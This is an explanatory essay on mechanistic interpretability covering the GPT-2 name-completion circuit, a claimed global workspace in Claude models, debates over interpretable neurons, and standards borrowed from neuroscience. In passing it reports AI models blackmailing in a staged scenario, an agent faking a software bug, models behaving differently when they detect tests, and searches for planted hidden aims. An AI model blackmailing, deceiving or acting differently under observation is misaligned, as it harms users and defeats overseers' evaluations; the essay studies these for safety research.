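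- At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same result by a longer route. Previous token heads have already marked "went" as the word that followed a "John", and the induction heads look for that mark.
- At "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") read this record from the second "John" and steer the next group away from the first one.
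- Name mover heads, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly Mary.

The model also has negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this reduces the training loss when the model is wrong. Backup name mover heads take over the copying when researchers ablate the main name movers.

### How the team worked out each group's role

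The team worked backwards from the answer. They used activation patching, with replacement values from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, but changed each head's output only along a chosen route. They started with the direct route to the final answer. If the patch reduced Mary's lead over John, the head mattered for that route. This identified the name movers. The team then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and continued back towards the start of the sentence.

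These experiments showed which heads mattered, but not what they did. To test whether the name movers copy names, the team calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which serves as a modest null model.

Another experiment tested whether, at the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the name "John" or the position of the first "John". The team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position signal was different. The resulting reduction in Mary's lead was at least 88% of the reduction from patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that reduction, so the heads pass on the position.

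The circuit leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers. The model still did well when Wang and colleagues ablated any one of these layers after the first, but it could not do the task when they ablated all of them. The neurons must contribute something, but the team left identifying it to later work.

### What the 87% measures

In the full model, Mary's score was on average 3.56 higher than John's, a difference that makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. When the team ran the circuit alone, with every other head fixed at its average output, the difference was 3.10, which makes Mary about 22 times as likely. The circuit's published faithfulness of 87% is 3.10 divided by 3.56.

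The team took those average outputs from sentences with three different names. The replaced heads could therefore still signal that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John but not why it predicts a name at all. This distinction may also explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on the task, while Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. If the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%, it has chosen correctly between the names, but it would be wrong on a test that counts only the most likely next word.

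An average can also hide errors. If the full model's leads on two sentences are 2 and 5, and the circuit's are 5 and 2, the averages match although the circuit is wrong about both sentences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network can greatly change a circuit's score, and concluded that such scores partly reflect the researchers' choices. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) shows a similar problem for circuits that software found in GPT-2 small, where the gap between rival methods was much smaller under one measure of faithfulness than under another. The 87% is therefore the circuit's score under one particular test.

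Wang's team also tried a harder test, called completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the removal should affect both equally. It did when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But the team also searched for sets that would affect the two differently, building each set one head at a time. With some of these sets removed, the leads differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the circuit's entire lead.

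A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did at least as well on faithfulness. Its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit did worse than the larger one when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them. When the team searched for the worst set to remove, both circuits did about equally badly. Faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit, even though the backup heads are real and matter when the main ones fail.

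Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned such criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They applied the tests to six published circuits, including this one. Circuits that researchers had planted in a network met the ideal criteria, which shows that the tests can be passed. Circuits found in trained networks met the criteria only to varying degrees.

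An even stricter standard would require researchers to replace parts of the network with their interpretations of those parts. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues propose axioms that include this requirement, and apply them to two models, one trained on modular addition and the other on a logic problem. In GPT-2, a researcher could replace the output of the S-inhibition heads with a signal meaning "avoid the fourth word" and check whether the model still answers "Mary".

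### Sentences the circuit was not built on

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages such as "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary had a good day. John gave some milk to". To check that the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors, they also tried passages in which that sentence repeated John instead.

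| Passage | Mary's average lead | How often the model preferred John |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was right, and the control rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But the team acknowledged that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The result also shows that the three-step procedure is incomplete. When both names are repeated, step 2 eliminates both and leaves no name to output, yet the model still rated Mary more likely about 77% of the time.

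In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts where the described procedure should fail. The circuit still worked, and the model reused all of its heads with some additional connections. So the list of heads generalised better than the description of what they compute. A researcher who had only checked whether the same heads were active would have missed the error in the description.

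Early work also overlooked the order of the two names in the original sentences. "When Mary and John went" and "When John and Mary went" both lead to "Mary" if John is giving. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to trace how the model handles each order. The results closely matched the heads Wang found, but the mechanisms for the two orders differed subtly.

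Circuits that software finds seem to transfer less well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits found using one form of sentence on other forms, with a score of 1 normally meaning a perfect match. With one fast search method, a circuit found using ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found using sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found using them. Because that circuit scored so low even on the sentences used to find it, these results cast more doubt on the search method than on the heads that Wang's team identified by hand.

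There is less reason to expect the explanation to hold in other models. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that a small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the answer. Some of those heads didn't attend to either name, so they must work differently from the name movers in the smaller model.

### A workspace in Claude

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes a claim about much larger models and a much wider range of behaviour. The claim borrows from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes running in parallel and a shared workspace of limited capacity. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes, so a person can talk about it and reason with it. The paper gives the example of a person reading. Their brain adjusts their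 posture without their noticing, but they can describe and control a plan to go shopping.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something similar to a global workspace. They say the representations that a model can put into words also hold the intermediate steps of its silent reasoning and serve many tasks, while routine processing mostly does not use them. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experiences.

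They find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would change the activations in the final layer, at the same word or any later one. For layer ℓ, this gives the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at word t, h_final,t′ is the list in the final layer at the same or a later word t′, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The averaging picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, rather than their effect in one context.

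The lens therefore assigns each vocabulary word a direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used for most of the experiments, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activations alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

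Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the answer. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The team also tested whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. For each unspoken concept, they computed a direction without the lens by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. They then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of prompts. Swapping the outside part did so on 28%, and on 6% when the team also stopped the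 concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters more, because both parts came from the same direction, which was chosen independently of the lens.

A workspace should also make one representation useful for many tasks. The team applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and ran similar tests with months, animals and numbers. The swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may represent them badly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

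### Which tasks need the workspace?

In another experiment, the team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

That difference fits the theory, but it is only a one-way dissociation. Continuing the passage may be harder to disrupt than naming its language, since the Spanish words were still there to continue from. Researchers could rule this out by finding a change outside the J-space that makes the model continue in French while still calling the passage Spanish.

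The team then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each word. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions or its judgements of whether a text was positive. Translation and sonnet writing became much worse. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have held internally. On ordinary text, the removal changed most predictions much less than it changed answers to two-step questions.

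Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic" and suggest that independence from the J-space could define the word. If researchers accept that definition, no result can contradict the claim that automatic tasks don't need the workspace. Researchers should instead list in advance which tasks they expect to need it. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot yet predict this for an arbitrary task.

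### How much of a workspace is it?

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, responded in three separate pieces at Anthropic's invitation. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims of increasing strength:

- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
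- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it is used.
- The stream works as the brain theory describes, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

They find strong evidence for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second and much less for the third. Accessible representations could all show up in the lens even if they entered the J-space and affected later processing in many unrelated ways. Their unusually wide effects don't rule this out, because the lens selects directions partly for their effects. Random directions are therefore too easy a comparison. A better null model would use other directions with an equally large average effect on the output.

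The J-space is also unlikely to be the exact set of representations the model uses. It has a direction only for concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. In some layers, the network amplified some sparse autoencoder features even more strongly than the lens's own directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only partly captures the workspace.

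### Predictions made in advance

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that Anthropic borrowed. In the first draft of their response, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They suggested gradually varying the strength of a stimulus and checking whether the J-space switches on abruptly.

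In a related experiment added later, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for one country's name with the input for another, in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the workspace starts according to other measurements, the activations were close to those for one country or the other.

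This test could have contradicted the theory, but the activations as a whole also switched sharply, only somewhat less so than the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work by Janiak and others that found such sharp boundaries in middle layers. The switch may therefore be a general property of those layers and not a sign of a workspace.

The team also used the theory to devise a new way to train a model. If silent reasoning uses representations of things the model might say, then training it to say something in one situation might change how it reasons in another. The team interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on ethical principles. When tested without interruptions on cases where an agent had faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics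 and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

Nanda, who wrote the third response, found this interesting but thought several other theories could have led someone to try the same training. He also questioned a blackmail experiment. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario, but did in 13 of 180 after the team removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The removal might simply have stopped the model from writing such words, and the changed text could then have changed its decision.

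### A repeat on another model

Nanda was persuaded that models do keep intermediate steps in a kind of working memory. Together with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer, and repeated some of the experiments:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
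| Reasoning across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result for two-step facts matters most, because the contrast between swapping the animal and swapping the number showed that Claude's intermediate step didn't already contain the answer. Nanda suspects that Qwen could handle only easy facts, in which the intermediate step and the answer, such as France and Paris, have closely related directions. He also thinks that experimenter error or a weaker model could explain the two failures. These explanations are reasonable, and researchers could check them by repeating the tests on a stronger open model with harder questions. *J-Space*, an article from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an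 open model.

### The results side by side

Researchers have tested the older circuit in more ways, but the claim about it is much narrower. A blank cell in the table means there is no result to report.

| Test | Name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small | Global workspace in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Did the method recover known answers? | | Partly: in models trained to have hidden aims, the lens showed related words such as "bias" and "trick" |
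| Does the result beat a null model? | Partly: name movers copied names far more often than average heads did | Partly: J-space directions beat random ones, but the lens selects for influence |
| Do interventions establish what each part does? | Mostly for the main groups of heads; not for the layers of neurons | Partly: swaps show how the model uses a concept, not how the concept enters the J-space |
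| Does only one explanation fit? | Failed: a simpler circuit was at least as faithful | Failed so far: the evidence also fits accessible representations with no unified workspace |
| Does it predict new cases? | Partly: repeating both names caused errors, but the procedure implies no answer at all | Partly: sharp switching and the new training method worked, but other explanations remain |
| Does it hold outside the inputs and models studied? | Mixed: the heads generalised to altered prompts better than the procedure did | Mixed: some results held on Qwen, while rhyme planning and arithmetic did not |

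## Is a neural network easier or harder to explain than a cell or a brain?

Neither the name-completion circuit nor the workspace in Claude passed every test, although the researchers who proposed them had better access to their subject than any biologist has. That access makes some lessons from the older sciences less important for interpretability, but others matter more because neural networks have awkward properties that cells and brains lack.

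### What a researcher can do to a network

A neural network is easier to record completely than a worm's nervous system. The worm's wiring predicted its neurons' responses poorly, partly because neurons also signal through neuropeptides, which a wiring map leaves out. In a network, one part can affect another only through numbers that a researcher can record. Researchers therefore have less reason to worry about missing routes, but more reason to worry about chance patterns like those in the dead salmon scan, because they search millions of values rather than 130,000 voxels.

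A researcher can also intervene on a neural network exactly, for example by setting one activation to zero. She doesn't have to check that a drug hasn't leaked into a neighbouring brain area, as Otchy's team did, or that a morpholino isn't simply toxic, as Rossi's team did. But even a precise ablation can disrupt later layers, as silencing Nif disrupted HVC in the finches.

A researcher can rebuild part of a neural network, which gives some of the strongest evidence for an explanation and is rarely possible in a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists early examples of interventions on networks. In 2018, Bau and colleagues switched off neurons in an image generator, which removed trees and windows from its pictures. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a large part of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the original.

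Two laboratories that download the same model have identical copies, so individual differences between the copies can't explain a failed replication. Chen's mice, by contrast, differed in how their hemispheres shared the work, so a failed replication in mice may only mean that the second group of animals was different. Individual differences do matter for networks when someone generalises from one network to another.

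Biologists can't rerun evolution, but researchers can retrain a small network from new random weights and see which parts of a mechanism reappear. The crab's lesson, that different settings can produce the same rhythm, is therefore more useful in interpretability, where researchers can test for such variation directly. Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, which found that when sparse autoencoders were trained from different random starts, individual features were often unstable but the larger subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Few people could afford to repeat the training of the biggest models.

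Null tests are also easy to run on a neural network, whereas a neuroscientist in 2009 needed scanner time to run one on a dead salmon. Interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse for omitting them.

### What makes a network harder

A neurologist expects to find the substantia nigra, a cluster of cells that helps control movement, in the same place in every patient, but nobody can look up the equivalent part in a new language model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Lazebnik's plea for a shared, precise language therefore applies even more strongly to neural networks, but it is also harder to act on.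 Engineers could agree on a symbol for a capacitor because they already agreed on what a capacitor was, whereas interpretability researchers do not yet agree on what a model's features are.

Large models have up to trillions of parameters. A researcher knows the exact value of each, whereas the growth factor modellers had to estimate their 48 rates. But she doesn't know which combinations of parameters matter for a given behaviour, so the lesson about stiff and sloppy combinations still applies, on a far larger scale.

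Developers also replace their models within months, whereas biologists still use the worm's 1986 wiring diagram because the worm has hardly changed. An October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire drew on the model Qwen3-32B, but the technical follow-up in November studied a newer one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An explanation can become outdated before anyone has checked it. This strengthens the engineers' lesson that a model needs a stated range of validity, since someone has to work out what carries over to the next version.

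A neural network's inputs are also open-ended, so Oreskes and her co-authors' objection to the word "validated" is stronger here than for the engine's coolant.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, which a squid's nerve fibre can't do. Some diesel cars have done something similar. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and kept the exhaust clean only during them. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring emissions on the road. Making tests resemble real use is much more important for language models, and also harder, because a developer can't be sure that the model won't distinguish her test from ordinary use.

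On balance, a network is easier to experiment on than a brain, but harder to draw lasting conclusions about.

### Are neurons the right parts after all?

Many researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons because a neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, a property called polysemanticity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives this reason, and attributes polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two ideas are distinct. Superposition forces some neurons to respond to more than one feature, but a neuron could respond to a mixture of things for other reasons.

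Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire on 15 October 2026, argues that those other reasons account for most of the famous evidence. Cammarata, who had helped to establish the view the essay disputes, labelled it a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

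Cammarata also withdrew the original example of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

He proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron develops new functions from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

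When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, but the same size and data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In the original, almost none had been. This is good evidence that the architecture caused much of the mess in that layer. It says less about language models, for which the evidence comes from audits:

| Network | What counted as success | Share |
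|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for over half the variation in the neuron's activity | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% of 500 random neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The pole had one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% of poles |

The GPT-2 XL sample comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, since neurons in many models can output both kinds of value. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that another 7% of poles had two related jobs and that he and his colleagues did not yet understand 2–4% of them.

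In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The figures in the table come from different networks and different tests. Even the two rows for GPT-2 XL aren't comparable. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to hundreds of other things has one main meaning, but the word "Titanic" might account for less than half the variation in its activity.

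Whether we count neurons or poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides) matters more than sampling error. With 500 random neurons, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But if every neuron had one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative, 100% of the poles would be clean, with a single job each, and none of the neurons would be. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

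Cammarata cautions against relying too heavily on the number, because it depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts and what she regards as one thing. He also says that calling a neuron polysemantic often means the observer hasn't yet found the right explanation. In one of his examples, a neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. But if any unexplained mixture might have a hidden theme, no neuron can count against the hypothesis. An auditor could add a null model by giving raters artificial mixtures of passages from unrelated neurons. If raters often found a single theme in those too, finding one in real neurons would be weak evidence for the hypothesis.

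### The objections and the follow-up

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. An OpenAI employee known as Roon suggested people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. Neither remark establishes whether someone else could use the labels to predict anything.

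The technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested that with descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B written by research agents. Given a description, a judge model distinguished passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a better test would be to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

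They also replaced neurons' strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation. And they used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion text fragments. That is an impressive prediction about unseen inputs. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons "genuinely polysemantic", a more modest conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

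They also claimed that few neurons matter at any moment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each text fragment to only a few of them. When the team ablated all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's average error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each fragment of text. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models. The post also points out that Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not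 7.8%. These results don't refute Cammarata's 90%, which is about how many jobs a neuron has. But they do show that someone who wants to explain one prediction may need hundreds of thousands of labels.

Other researchers had also been returning to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable over the full range. This supports both sides, since it suggests that a neuron's strongest responses are easier to interpret than its weaker ones.

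Examining a neuron's effects, as well as the inputs that activate it, can also make it easier to explain. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has a single function, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

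Neuroscientists have had a similar argument. Hu and colleagues recount how cells that responded to faces first seemed to explain how the brain represents objects. Researchers then studied the information that many cells carry jointly, and later how this joint activity changes over time. The earlier findings were still right, and some face cells do affect how animals see faces, but finding these cells did not explain how the brain recognises a face.

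### Readable parts, unpredictable behaviour

The microprocessor's parts are extremely easy to describe. Each of its 3,510 transistors only switches a current on or off, but Jonas and Kording still couldn't explain from the transistors how the chip runs a game. Researchers would benefit from having an equally clear label for every neuron in a language model, but they would still have to find out what the neurons do together.

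Hindustan Times reports Nanda's deliberately silly example of the difficulty. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Neither label would suggest this. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, too many to examine by hand.

Labels also leave errors, and tests on single neurons can't show how those errors would combine. If a researcher replaced thousands of neurons with simulations as good as Goodfire's, the missing 27% might largely cancel out, or it might add up and change the network's answer.

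Cammarata replies that understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts that worry people, because each part limits what its neighbours can be, as in a jigsaw. The whole-cell models give him some support, because combining measurements exposed errors that nobody had noticed in them separately. He calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative, but the idea suggests a good test. If the labels constrain one another, researchers should be able to predict what an unlabelled neuron does from its labelled neighbours before they look at what activates it.

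### Why absence is harder to show

A researcher can show that a model has a harmful tendency by producing one convincing case, but to show that it has none, she has to rule out every input and internal pathway that could lead to harmful behavior. She could try all four inputs to the XOR network. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 items has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 items, which is too many to try.

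She can test a sample instead. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the highest harmful rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives 10,000 test answers and none is harmful, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.03%. At that rate, a model that answers a million prompts a day could still give 300 harmful answers daily. The limit also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the model doesn't behave better because it detects a test.

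Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems, but researchers could understand most of a network and still miss a harmful mechanism. If they understood 97% of a network with a million neurons, the other 30,000 could easily contain one. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found groups of at most 128 neurons that tested as necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of new prompts. More than 200 groups of that size would fit among the 30,000. On the other 89.7% of prompts, the method found no group that passed, so a search for small groups can also miss mechanisms that work differently.

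Neurons with a known function may also have rare ones. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Such rare functions barely affect measures averaged over ordinary text. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in a million prompts, ablating the neurons behind it will hardly change the average error, so a researcher who discards weak activations could easily discard theirs.

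A failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there if the same search usually succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her model has a hidden aim, and her method for finding one never gives false alarms.

| Share of hidden aims the method finds | Chance of a hidden aim after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 1% |
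| 30% | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90) ≈ 7% |

She can estimate the first column by planting aims in test models, as Marks and colleagues did. But a method that finds 90% of planted aims might find only 30% of those that arise in ordinary training, and nobody has a collection of such aims to test it on. A failed search should therefore count for less than the method's record on planted aims suggests.

### Standards from other fields

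Several groups have each proposed borrowing standards for mechanistic claims from a different field. In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues drew on cognitive neuroscience, where researchers had already faced many of the problems that critics raise about interpretability. Hu and colleagues classify this proposal as a high-level conceptual framework, and think interpretability still lacks a general logic for moving from results to claims.

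Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by virtues taken from philosophy of science, such as simplicity and fruitfulness, which helps when two explanations fit the same data. But these virtues can conflict. For the name-completion task, the simpler circuit was at least as faithful, yet it left out backup heads that take over when others fail.

Palumbo and colleagues took their standard from program analysis. Computer scientists can prove things about a program by tracking a coarse description of each value instead of the value itself. For example, knowing that two numbers are odd is enough to show that their sum is even. An explanation of a network also replaces exact activations with coarse descriptions, so their axioms require the descriptions to predict each step, and the steps to work when combined. Theirs is the strictest of the proposals, and they have tried it on trained networks,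 though only two small ones.

Hu and colleagues offer six principles, numbered from zero. Cammarata's V-shape neuron is a convenient case for seeing what each would require:

0. Every inference depends on how the researcher measured. She should check whether the label "V shape" survives when she includes weak activations.
1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from many neurons together after excluding those that individually tracked it. She should therefore check whether other neurons carry the V shape too.
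2. Information that a network represents may not be information that it uses. She should change the neuron's output and see whether later layers respond. The car-and-dog circuit fails at this point, if Cammarata is right that nothing reads it.
3. Causal relevance is not causal role. If the neuron contributes a shape, ablating it should affect how the network classifies pointed cars more than rounded ones.
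4. The roles of the parts don't reveal how the parts are organised. She still has to find out how the neuron works with others, such as those for wheels or fur, and whether any of them can stand in for it.
5. The search should return to its starting point and look for what stays the same. If retrained networks detect V shapes with a different arrangement of neurons, the stable mechanism lies at a higher level than the single neuron.

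Researchers needn't follow Hu's six principles in order, and one study may address only a few. Hu's team illustrates them with published experiments on brains and networks but hasn't applied all six to a new explanation. Vilas's framework and the list of virtues are also mainly conceptual. Hu's principles seem the most useful for planning a study, because researchers can use them to identify missing experiments. They don't define when an explanation is good enough to accept, though Palumbo's axioms come closer to doing so.

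A sceptic could object that neuroscience has little to offer AI interpretability. Its standard methods failed to explain how a microprocessor works, though a microprocessor is much simpler than a brain, and researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for decades without being able to explain its behaviour. These failures are a good reason to be wary of neuroscience's tools for discovery.

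The objection is weaker against neuroscience's controls. Scanning a dead salmon exposed false positives even though nobody understood how a living salmon's brain works, and silencing both hemispheres of a mouse's brain revealed a redundancy that silencing one had not. Some of the failures on the chip may also have occurred because it ran only games, and interpretability researchers don't have to limit their tests in that way.
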